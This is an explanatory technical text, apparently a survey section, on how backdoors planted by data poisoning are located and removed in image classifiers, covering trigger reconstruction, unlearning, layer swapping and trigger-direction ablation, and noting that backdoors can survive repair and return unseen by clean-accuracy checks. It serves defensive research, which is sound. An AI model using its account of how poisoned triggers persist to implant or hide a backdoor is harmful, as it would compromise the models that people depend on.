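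*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes a comparison with some of these controls. The defence adds a shortcut branch to attract the backdoor. At random initialisation, gradients in the shortcut and the original branch were about equally large for both clean and poisoned images. Over the first six epochs, the ratio of shortcut to original-branch gradients stayed near 1 for clean images. For poisoned images, it rose to more than 20 with BadNets and more than 1,000 with two clean-label attacks. Neither the branches' initial scale nor a general drift during training can explain this difference. But the shortcut is designed to be easy for a backdoor to use, so the result does not show which layers a backdoor would occupy in a network without one.

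## Training on trigger inputs with correct labels as a defence

A defender can repair a backdoored network by training it further on inputs that carry the trigger but have their correct labels, such as images of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labelled "stop". These inputs produce large gradients because the network assigns high probability to the wrong label.

The gradient on one such input is $J_i^{\top}(\hat y_i - y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the correct label. The prediction $\hat y_i$ is close to the target label, so $\hat y_i - y_i$ is close to the label difference $d_i$. The gradients on the near-trigger inputs therefore sum to approximately $G_A$, the gradient of the target's total margin, and each training step lowers that margin. The gradient on a single input is nearly a difference between two class-score gradients, the kind of derivative that AGPD measures.

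A defender could instead keep the target label and use gradient ascent to raise the loss, but this starts slowly. In the toy network with the strengthened backdoor from the previous section, the patched stop sign gets a speed-limit probability of 0.999. The weight from the patch neuron to the speed-limit score has a gradient of 2.00 with the label "stop" and −0.002 with the label "speed limit". Descent with the label "stop" and ascent with the label "speed limit" both lower this weight, but ascent does so about 900 times more slowly at the start.

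Ascent also raises the scores of all the other classes, not just the correct one, in proportion to their current probabilities, so a third of the increase in the toy network goes to "warning". Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the defender has to decide when to stop ascent, whereas training with correct labels slows down by itself once the network gives the right answers.

Clean images provide a much weaker gradient for removing the backdoor than trigger inputs with correct labels do. The network already classifies most clean images correctly, so their errors are small. The weights into and out of a ReLU neuron that responds only to the trigger get no gradient from them.

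### With a recovered trigger

Defenders rarely have the trigger, but they can try to reconstruct it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat each class $t$ in turn as the possible target and search for a small patch that sends clean images to it:

$$\min_{m,\,r}\ \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,r),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $r$ is a pattern of colours, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The last term keeps the mask small. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, that class is probably the target, and its mask and pattern serve as the recovered trigger.

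To repair the network, Wang and colleagues usually trained it for one epoch on a tenth of the original clean training data, after adding the recovered trigger to 20% of those images without changing their labels. They compared this with using the attacker's original trigger instead and with using clean images alone. The table gives the attack success rate of the original trigger in each case.

| Network | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
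|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| TrojanNN, square trigger | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| TrojanNN, watermark trigger | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four networks, which have BadNets backdoors, the correctly labelled trigger inputs accounted for nearly all of the repair's effect. The largest loss of clean accuracy from repair with the recovered trigger was 3.6 percentage points, on the traffic signs.

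Training on clean images alone removed or nearly removed the backdoor from the two TrojanNN networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack retunes a few specific neurons, which ordinary training easily resets. The attack had also lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, so the clean images probably still produced sizeable errors and gradients.

### With adversarial stand-ins

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger once and then trains on it. It also assumes that most classes are not targets, so it fails on all-to-all backdoors. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, drop that assumption and alternate between searching and training. Their method, I-BAU, solves

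$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \rho}\ H(r,\theta), \qquad H(r,\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + r),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner step searches for one perturbation $r$ that, when added to every image, raises the loss under the correct labels as much as possible. The outer step trains the network to predict the correct labels with $r$ added. This shared perturbation resembles a fixed trigger more closely than the separate perturbations that standard adversarial training finds for each image.

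Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results over 20 runs. Zeng and colleagues blame the existing algorithm for finding shared perturbations, which adds up perturbations for individual images that may cancel, and the fact that the inner search never quite reaches the maximum. I-BAU therefore updates the weights with

$$\nabla_\theta H + \Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_r H .$$

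The first term is the gradient on correctly labelled stand-ins for trigger inputs. The second term accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, $\nabla_r H$ is zero and the second term vanishes, so this term matters when the search stops before reaching that maximum.

On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven single-target attacks from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%. It reduced the success rate of an all-to-all backdoor from 85.0% to 10.5%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 82.9%. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the success rate of one TrojanNN attack from almost 100% to 4%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

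A shared perturbation is a poorer stand-in for triggers that vary from image to image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, search for a separate perturbation $r_i$ for each image. They want perturbed images that fool the original backdoored network and the network under repair in the same way, since any trigger input that still works must do this. The search maximises

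$$\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[\ell\big(p_\theta(x_i+r_i), y_i\big) + \ell\big(p_{\text{bd}}(x_i+r_i), y_i\big)\Big] - \lambda_4\, \mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x_i+r_i),\, p_{\text{bd}}(x_i+r_i)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{bd}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the predictions of the original network and the one under repair. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical.

The training step minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty, $-\log(1-p_{\tilde y})$, on the perturbed ones, where $\tilde y$ is the original network's wrong answer and $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability the network under repair assigns to it. Differentiating the penalty gives the gradient-ascent step for the label $\tilde y$, multiplied by $p_{\tilde y}/(1-p_{\tilde y})$. In the toy network this factor is about 900, which removes the slow start. But the penalty still doesn't favour the correct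 class over the other alternatives to $\tilde y$.

Wei and colleagues measured how many trigger images regained their correct label and how many were still classified as the target. On a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack success rate fell to 1.53%, and 88.81% of the trigger images got their correct label, almost the same as the accuracy on clean images. When the trigger was a picture blended into the whole image, the success rate fell to 6.14%, but only 64.89% of the images were classified correctly. This may be partly because the penalty doesn't favour the correct class, but the blended picture also obscures the original image. I-BAU, which trains directly towards the correct class, restored the correct label for only 53.23% of the images with the same backdoor.

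### What a poor trigger estimate does to the gradient

An estimated trigger can be too weak to activate the backdoor. Suppose the defender of the toy network uses a patch at a tenth of its real strength. The patch neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.2, and the predicted probability of "speed limit" falls from 0.999 to 0.43. The gradient of the weight from the patch neuron to the speed-limit score is the product of the activation and the probability, so it shrinks from 2.00 to 0.085. The gradient still points in the right direction, but the repair will be slow and may stop before the network is given anything like the full trigger.

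The estimated trigger can also produce a large gradient in the wrong direction. If it causes misclassification through different neurons from the real trigger, its gradient has a small inner product with $G_T$, so training on it may hardly affect the real trigger. If it makes the network assign images to a class other than the target, training mainly lowers that class's margin.

The trigger may also lie outside the range of the search. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, changes some pixels a great deal. Wei and colleagues limited their search to changes of up to 0.2. Their method failed on Tiny ImageNet, where WaNet's largest change per image averaged 0.348, but worked on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172.

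Wang and colleagues give an example in which the recovered trigger activates the wrong neurons. For the TrojanNN square, the recovered trigger was about a tenth of the original's size and in a different part of the image. When they removed the 30% of penultimate neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger, its success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Training on the same recovered trigger reduced the original's success rate to 3.7%. Training on clean images alone had reduced it to 10.9%, so this result does not prove that training tolerates poor estimates of the trigger.

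Wang and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign network with nine triggers, which were identical white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. One round of recovery and repair removed only one of the nine triggers, and it took three rounds to bring the attack success rate below 5% for all of them.

### With clean images only

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness*, avoid estimating the trigger. They define unlearning as gradient ascent on the loss. Clean unlearning uses clean images and stops when clean accuracy has dropped to about 10%. Poison unlearning uses trigger images and stops when the attack success rate has dropped to about 10%. For each neuron $k$, they add up the changes in its weights:

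$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\theta^{\text{unlearned}}_{ki} - \theta^{\text{backdoored}}_{ki}\big| .$$

In the last convolutional layer of PreActResNet-18 networks with four kinds of backdoor, the amount each neuron changed in clean unlearning had a strong positive correlation with the amount it changed in poison unlearning. A defender can run clean unlearning without a trigger and use it to guess which neurons poison unlearning would change most.

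Lin and colleagues also measured each neuron's average gradient norm during one epoch of clean unlearning, and it was larger in backdoored networks than in a clean one. They connect this with larger activations, which produce larger gradients on the weights they feed into. In one comparison, the highest average activation of any neuron was 1.71 in a backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one.

One repair method has two stages. The first runs clean unlearning on a copy of the network and selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. It then takes the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most and sets them to zero in the original network. The second stage fine-tunes the result on clean images with a penalty on the length of the gradient, the same kind that Zhou and colleagues later used for speech recognition.

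Lin and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, giving the defender clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table compares attack success rates after ordinary fine-tuning and after the two-stage repair.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 1.48% | 1.31% |
| Blended picture | 99.92% | 96.11% | 2.61% |
| Input-Aware (varies by image) | 98.26% | 1.72% | 1.94% |
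| Low-frequency pattern | 99.28% | 78.44% | 2.64% |
| SIG (wave pattern, clean-label) | 98.27% | 2.37% | 1.27% |
| SSBA (varies by image) | 97.86% | 74.79% | 1.66% |
| TrojanNN | 100.00% | 5.99% | 5.06% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 0.88% |
| Average | 97.29% | 34.75% | 2.18% |

Average clean accuracy was 91.70% after the two-stage repair, slightly higher than before it. The repair's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came mostly from the blended-picture, low-frequency and SSBA attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated the BadNets backdoor here, whereas training on clean images hardly affected it in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They trained for a single epoch, which may explain part of the difference.

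### Do the weights that move hold the backdoor?

The strongest evidence that the backdoor depends on the selected weights is that, for four attacks, setting them to zero reduced the attack success rate to zero before any fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, so the selection also included weights that the ordinary task needs. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the effect depends on which weights are selected.

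Lin and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much their activations change when the trigger is added to an image, a measure that requires the real trigger. Neurons with high unlearning scores overlapped with this ranking more than neurons chosen by four other methods did.

The correlation between the two kinds of unlearning is weaker evidence. The score uses absolute changes, so it doesn't show that the two procedures move the backdoor in opposite directions. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, activations on trigger images rose during clean unlearning and fell during poison unlearning, while activations on clean images changed little. A neuron with large activations or outgoing weights may also change a lot regardless of what the network unlearns. Repeating the comparison in a clean network with two unrelated sets of images would test this.

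Even training on the real trigger with correct labels can change weights that held none of the backdoor. In the toy network with the stronger backdoor, the patched stop sign labelled "stop" gives the weight from the patch input to the patch neuron a gradient of 4.0. The weight from the shape input to the same neuron gets the same gradient, although that weight is zero and plays no part in the backdoor. A training step makes it negative, so the shape of a stop sign starts to suppress the patch neuron.

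Clean unlearning can also miss weights, because it depends on backdoor neurons being somewhat active on clean images. A neuron that is inactive on every clean image has no gradient on those images, so its score is zero however much it contributes to the backdoor.

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning*, apply clean unlearning to the whole network but inspect only the last layer, where each neuron is the row of weights for one class. They argue that clean unlearning tends to change the target class's row because raising the target class's output on an image from another class increases the loss. In their example, which used a blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 with class 0 as the target, they flagged rows that scored above 3.5. These included row 0, which scored 23.2, but also row 6, which was not the target and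 scored 12.4.

They gave both rows new random weights and trained the whole network on clean images, with a penalty if the rows returned to their old directions. The attack success rate was 28.1% after three epochs and 0.49% after eight. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with clean images equal to 1% of the training data, the average attack success rate fell from 98.18% to 1.23%. This doesn't show that the last layer held the backdoors, because the hidden layers could also change during the repair.

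Lin and colleagues' method of selecting weights seems less reliable in other networks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports a test of it on ResNet-18 networks with six attacks. The average attack success rate was still 47.38% on CIFAR-10 and 74.99% on German traffic signs. The test used ordinary fine-tuning because the gradient penalty had lowered accuracy too much. This change alone probably does not explain the result, since ordinary fine-tuning after the zeroing step left an attack success rate of at most 7.6% in Lin and colleagues' own experiments. The settings may have been unsuitable, because clean accuracy also fell to 29% on the CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor.

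### Rebuilding the trigger's effect on hidden features

The same paper reconstructs the change that the trigger causes in the penultimate features instead of the trigger itself. For each class $k$, its method finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (W_k - W_j)\cdot(a_i + s_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k .$$

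The vector $a_i$ holds the penultimate features of clean image $i$, and $W_k$ is the last-layer row for class $k$. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum. The class with an unusually short vector is the suspected target $t$. The method identified the target for all six attacks on each of three datasets, although the threshold for "unusually short" depended on the dataset.

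The repair then trains the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the shift:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(W a_i + b,\, y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(W(a_i + s_t) + b,\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

In the last layer, the second term acts much like a correctly labelled trigger input, because the network initially assigns the shifted features to the target class. The hidden layers, however, process only clean images, so a neuron there that responds only to the trigger still gets no gradient. The last layer can learn to tolerate the shift, and the hidden layers can change how they represent clean images, but the repair does not directly train the hidden layers to stop detecting the trigger.

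The average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 99.71% to 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.82% to 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. The defence was least effective against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was still 10.88%.

The repair also worked fairly well when it used a randomly chosen class's vector at each step instead of the target's, with an average attack success rate of 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 3.94% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that training sometimes picked the correct vector by chance. But Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so this would happen in only about one step in 200. Training on many different shifts may have widened the margins between classes in general, which would also make the backdoor less effective. Random vectors reduced accuracy more, to 53.81% on Tiny ImageNet compared with 58.88% when the repair used the target's vector.

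### When the backdoor comes back

Removing weights or neurons usually lowers clean accuracy, so defenders fine-tune the network afterwards, which can restore part of the backdoor. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four attacks, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images raised the attack success rate from zero to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty raised it to between 1.4% and 2.6%.

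The rebounds were much larger when *Robust Backdoor Removal* used the reconstructed vectors to choose which neurons to remove. The table shows the attack success rate for some of these networks.

| Dataset and attack | After removing neurons | After fine-tuning on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 37.74% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNN | 69.89% | 97.86% |
| CIFAR-10, LIRA (learned, near-invisible trigger) | 87.60% | 26.02% |
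| German traffic signs, BadNets | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| German traffic signs, TrojanNN | 45.74% | 99.20% |

The fine-tuning images contained no triggers, so the networks could not have relearned these backdoors from the data. Enough of each backdoor must have survived in the remaining weights for ordinary training to make it effective again. Wang and colleagues had seen similar redundancy in a traffic-sign network. The attack still worked when they kept only the 1% of penultimate-layer neurons that responded most to the trigger, but stopping it required removing almost 30%.

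Clean accuracy does not show whether the backdoor has returned. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the BadNets attack rose from 37.74% back to 100% while clean accuracy rose from 88.87% to 93.66%, so a defender without the trigger would have seen only an improvement.

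## Swapping and removing parts to test where a backdoor is stored

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to the weights. Whether a layer stores a backdoor, in the practical sense, depends on the effect of a large change, either removing the layer's contribution or replacing the layer with its counterpart from a clean network. The effects of the small and large changes can be very different, even in the toy network.

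In the version with the stronger backdoor, the weight from the patch neuron to the speed-limit score is 4.0, and the patched stop sign gets a speed-limit probability of 0.999. The derivative of that probability with respect to the weight is only 0.0022. Based on this derivative alone, setting the weight to zero would lower the probability by about 0.009. In fact the probability drops to 0.23, a change 86 times as large, and the network correctly classifies the sign as "stop". The derivative is tiny because the probability is already close to one.

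Working with class scores avoids this saturation, but the gradient can still be wrong about the effect of removing two weights together. If $u$ is the weight from the patch input to the patch neuron and $v$ is the weight from that neuron to the speed-limit score, the target's margin over "stop" is $uv - 0.8$, which is 7.2 for $u = 2$ and $v = 4$. The gradient gives the correct drop in margin, 8, for removing either weight alone. For removing both, it gives a drop of 16, but the actual drop is still 8, because once one weight is gone the other has no effect.

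The discrepancy is the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this term in gradient estimates of the effect of replacing part of a language model's activations. The error came mainly from non-linear steps later in the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the replaced part alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so an analyst cannot correct the estimate from that part alone.

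Saturation also causes errors in real models. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed effects to attention weights that are close to their limits. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), gradient estimates for individual connections explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

Gradients are still useful for deciding what to measure. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that errors in gradient-based estimates on one prompt often have the same sign, so a small sample of real interventions can correct the remaining estimates. On one model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure only the largest estimates. Such shortcuts are hardly needed for whole layers,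 because a network has perhaps a few dozen of them and testing each one takes a single pass over the test images.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A layer is necessary for a backdoor if replacing it with a clean version stops the backdoor. It is sufficient if transplanting it into a clean network creates the backdoor. Both properties come in degrees. Let $R_b$ and $R_c$ be the attack success rates of the backdoored and clean networks. Let $R_{b-l}$ be the rate for the backdoored network with a clean layer $l$, and $R_{c+l}$ the rate for the clean network with a backdoored layer $l$. Then

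$$N_l = \frac{R_b - R_{b-l}}{R_b - R_c}, \qquad S_l = \frac{R_{c+l} - R_c}{R_b - R_c}$$

measure necessity and sufficiency. A value of 1 means that the swap has the full effect and 0 means that it has none. Values outside this range are possible because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out for a similar score, an intervention can overshoot.

In a two-layer network, putting the clean first layer into the backdoored network gives the same network as putting the backdoored last layer into the clean one. Therefore $N_1 + S_2 = 1$, and the first layer is fully necessary exactly when the last layer is not sufficient at all. In a deeper network, the same identity relates the necessity of each layer to the combined sufficiency of all the others.

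The toy network shows how much the answer depends on the clean network. The table compares the original backdoored version, with $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, with three possible clean networks that differ from it only in these two weights. Each entry is the target's margin on the patched stop sign, so the backdoor works if it is positive.

| Clean $u$ and $v$ | Clean network | Backdoored first layer, clean last layer | Clean first layer, backdoored last layer | Backdoored network |
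|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 and 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With the first clean network, the backdoor works only when both backdoored layers are present. With the last one, either backdoored layer is enough, because the clean network already responds weakly to the patch and either layer can push that response over the threshold.

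The middle row is the hardest case for finding a single location. The clean network already has a neuron that detects yellow patches, perhaps to help it recognise warning signs, but the neuron has no connection to the speed-limit score. In the swapping tests, the last layer is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, and the first layer is neither. The backdoor still depends on the detector in the first layer, but swapping cannot reveal this because it only finds differences between the two networks, and both have the detector.

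Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two patterns as AND and OR gates. They replace activations instead of weights, copying them from a run on one input into a run on another. In an AND gate, both parts must work, so restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either does. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so breaking only one has no effect. They also warn about backup components, which become active only when another part fails. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the main component made it look much less important than it was.

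### Swapping layers between two networks

In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), Zhuang, Yu and colleagues made both kinds of swap in a five-layer convolutional network that classifies small pictures of clothing. They trained the network on clean data until it converged, then trained a copy further on poisoned data. When they replaced a single layer of the backdoored copy with its clean version, the attack success rate stayed high for every layer except one. That layer was also the only one whose backdoored version created a working backdoor when they moved it into the clean network.

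The network has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer, a fully connected layer of 128 ReLU neurons and a final layer with ten outputs. The 128-neuron layer, whose activations are the penultimate features, is the critical one. The final layer was neither necessary nor sufficient for the backdoor.

Zhuang and colleagues also put every backdoored layer except the critical one into the clean network, and the backdoor did not work. This produces the same network as putting the clean critical layer into the backdoored copy, so it is not additional evidence.

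Their result resembles the middle row of the table. The clean convolutional layers must already have passed on some trace of the trigger, or the transplanted layer would have had no signal to respond to. The clean final layer could already identify the target class from the features that the transplanted layer produced. Training on poisoned data only had to teach the transplanted layer to turn the trace into those features. The critical layer stayed the same when the trigger was in a different part of the picture. That makes sense if the convolutional filters detect simple edges anywhere and the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position.

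### Why the networks need a shared history

The swaps are meaningful because the backdoored network started as a copy of the clean one. Most of its neurons still have similar functions to those in the same positions in the clean network, so a layer from one network can usually work with the remaining layers of the other.

Layers from separately trained networks may not work together. Reordering the two hidden neurons of the original toy network leaves its outputs unchanged, so both versions have the same backdoor. But putting the reordered network's last layer into the original network reverses the backdoor's effect. An ordinary stop sign then gets the label "speed limit", and a stop sign with the patch gets the label "stop".

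An experimenter should also measure clean accuracy after each swap, because if it collapses along with the attack success rate, the swap may have broken the network. A successful transplant is stronger evidence than a successful removal, since random damage is unlikely to make the network classify triggered images, and only those, as the attacker's class. A second clean copy, trained further on clean data for as long, would show how much of each effect comes from the extra training.

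Adding the backdoor by further training a clean network may also affect which layers store it. The clean network's features are already well developed, so reusing them may be the easiest way to add a backdoor. In a network trained on poisoned images from the start, the backdoor could be spread over more layers.

### Larger networks and other triggers

In larger networks, Zhuang and colleagues looked for a set of layers that together were sufficient to produce the backdoor behavior. They ranked the layers by how far the attack success rate fell when they replaced each one in the backdoored network with its clean version. They then copied backdoored layers into the clean network in that order until the attack success rate reached a chosen share of the backdoored network's rate, usually 95%. They call the copied layers backdoor-critical.

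This procedure may not find the smallest possible set. If two layers can compensate for each other, replacing either one has little effect, so both rank low even if they matter. A layer can also be included because of its rank even though it isn't necessary.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the type of trigger made a large difference.

| Trigger | Critical layers | Is the last layer critical? |
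|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes | about 9% | yes, for all three shapes tested |
| Varies between images | 17 layers (41%) | – |
| Instagram-style filter | 3 convolutional layers (7%) | no |

Only a small subset of VGG-19's layers was critical, too. Repeating the analysis on ResNet-18 with different starting weights gave mostly the same critical layers, but their number depended on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, it grew from 7 after 20 epochs to 10 after 50. At a rate of 0.1, it was 4 or 5 throughout. In two transformer models that classify the sentiment of sentences, the final layer was not critical.

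These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, who found that most layers were not needed to remember mislabelled images. In another of their experiments, they replaced one layer at a time in a finished network with the same layer from an earlier epoch. Restoring the final layers to their state from before epoch 30 hardly affected the network's memory of the wrong labels, even though it had learned fewer than 20% of them by then. The layers that mattered varied in depth between architectures, and they mattered for correctly labelled images too. Maini and colleagues could also change the prediction for a mislabelled image by removing a handful of neurons, but those neurons were scattered over many layers.

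Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since a shared trigger takes fewer weight changes to learn than many unrelated errors. This is plausible, but the replacement layers also came from different sources. Maini and colleagues took them from a partly trained version of the same network, while Zhuang and colleagues took them from a clean network that had already converged.

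Backdoors written directly into the weights leave no poisoned-training gradient to analyse, so an inspector can only study the weights and what they do.

### Where poisoned and benign features differ most

A clean version of the network is often unavailable. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, instead compared the activations of different images within a single backdoored network. At each layer, they averaged the activations of some benign images of the target class. They measured the cosine similarity between this average and the activations of other images that the network assigned to that class, both genuine members and images carrying the trigger.

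The comparison covered six attacks on two architectures and two datasets. The gap between the genuine and the triggered images grew with depth, usually peaked in the second half of the network, and then shrank as the triggered images came to resemble the target class. Many detectors examine the penultimate layer, but the gap was not always largest there. With a BadNets patch on German traffic signs, for example, the two groups looked much alike by the last layer of the feature extractor in MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network.

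The choice of layer matters a great deal. Jebreel and colleagues choose layers using only benign images. They find the layer where the similarity among images of the same class rises most sharply, and use that layer and the two before it. The largest gap was in one of these three layers in every case they tested except the warping attack WaNet on MobileNetV2. The table shows the share of triggered images that each of three detectors caught with the BadNets patch on traffic signs.

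| Detector | Features before the fully connected layers | Features from the selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% |
| Jebreel and colleagues' detector | 1.3% | 99.99% |

The false-alarm rates were between 2% and 9% in all six cases, so the improvement did not come from flagging more images of every kind. The range of useful layers can be narrow. In a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, the detector caught 69% of triggered images using layer 7 alone, 98% using layer 8, 60% using layer 9 and none using layer 10. Layer 10 appears to be the output layer, where triggered images should look like the target class whenever the backdoor works.

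A large gap does not show that a layer stores the backdoor, because Jebreel and colleagues observed activations without changing anything. Part of the gap also comes from the difference between the classes rather than from the trigger. Even without the yellow square, a stop sign would move away from the speed-limit average as the network separated the classes. Adding untriggered images from the source classes to the comparison would show how much of the gap is due to the trigger.

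Where the gap closes is more informative. An ordinary stop sign should stay far from the speed-limit average through to the output, while a triggered one eventually moves towards it. If triggered stop signs already look like speed-limit signs before the last layer, the hidden layers have done most of the conversion to the target class. The layers between the largest gap and the point where the two groups look alike would be good candidates for a swap test.

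### Adding and subtracting a trigger direction

The section on the last layer introduced the average activation difference that Karayalçin and colleagues added to clean images in vision transformers. At layer $l$, this trigger direction is

$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,\,x_t)\in P} \big(x_t^{l} - x^{l}\big),$$

where $P$ is the set of image pairs, $x$ without the trigger and $x_t$ with it. Anything the two images have in common cancels, including the source class. They calculated one version of $r^l$ from the class token, which the last layer reads, and another from all the tokens together.

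Adding $r^l$ to a clean image tests whether the direction is sufficient to activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image tests whether the direction is necessary. For each network, Karayalçin and colleagues reported the layer where the combined effect of the two operations increased most over the previous layer. The averages below cover 33 networks.

| Tokens changed | Clean images sent to the target class | Triggered images given their correct label |
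|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

Adding the direction to the class token alone worked much better than subtracting it. The backdoor may act like an OR gate, where later blocks can pick up the trigger again from the image patches after the subtraction. Another possible reason is that subtracting too much pushes the image towards another wrong class.

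The class token starts to carry the trigger around the middle of the network when the trigger is a subtle change spread over the whole image, as in WaNet, and later when it is a clearly visible fixed pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues saw the same contrast in two other kinds of vision transformer. Changing the summary of the whole image worked from the middle layers onwards with WaNet, but only in the last few layers with a BadNets patch.

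They explain the difference by how the network can detect each trigger. A subtle distortion leaves similar traces in every patch, so each token can detect it separately and the network can combine the results early. A fixed picture looks different in each patch, so the network has to learn a separate detector for each part and combine the results later. This applies even to a picture blended faintly into the whole image, so the difference depends on whether the trigger's traces are alike across patches, not just on how much of the image the trigger covers.

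Adding a single average difference to all the tokens worked less well in early layers for triggers that vary from image to image than for fixed patterns, because the average does not match the trigger on any particular image.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Adding and subtracting vectors affects one layer at a time. Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the direction from the network permanently. With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens by

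$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

Multiplying the new matrix on the left by $\hat r^{\top}$ gives zero, so its output no longer has any component along $\hat r$. The same direction was used for every matrix.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Triggered images classified correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6%, 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% | 84.6% |
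| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9%, 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0%, 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7%, 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% | 64.7% |

Most of the remaining attack success came from one case, the blended picture on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training images poisoned, that attack's success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The rate ended below 5% for every other attack.

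Average accuracy falls only slightly after the edit, but accuracy on one class can fall much more. Karayalçin and colleagues also list precision and recall, apparently for the target class. In a CIFAR-100 network with a TrojanNN backdoor, recall fell from 90% to zero, so the network no longer recognised any genuine member of that class. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6% because the class makes up 1% of the test images. With WaNet on the same dataset, recall fell from 75% to 14%. The losses were smaller in most of the Tiny ImageNet networks.

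In these cases, the direction probably contained part of the network's representation of the target class as well as the trigger, so the edit would have stopped the attack partly by making it hard for the network to predict the target class for any image. Triggered images often regained their correct labels, but this could still happen if the correct class was the network's next best answer. An edit that lowers attack success without lowering recall on the target class is much better evidence that the network no longer responds to the trigger.

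In a separate experiment, Karayalçin and colleagues searched, without using the trigger direction, for tiny changes to triggered images that would make the network give a different answer. In the later layers, these changes consistently moved the activations against the trigger direction, which supports the idea that the direction is involved in the backdoor. But this happened whether or not the image returned to its original class, so moving against the direction is not enough to restore the right answer.

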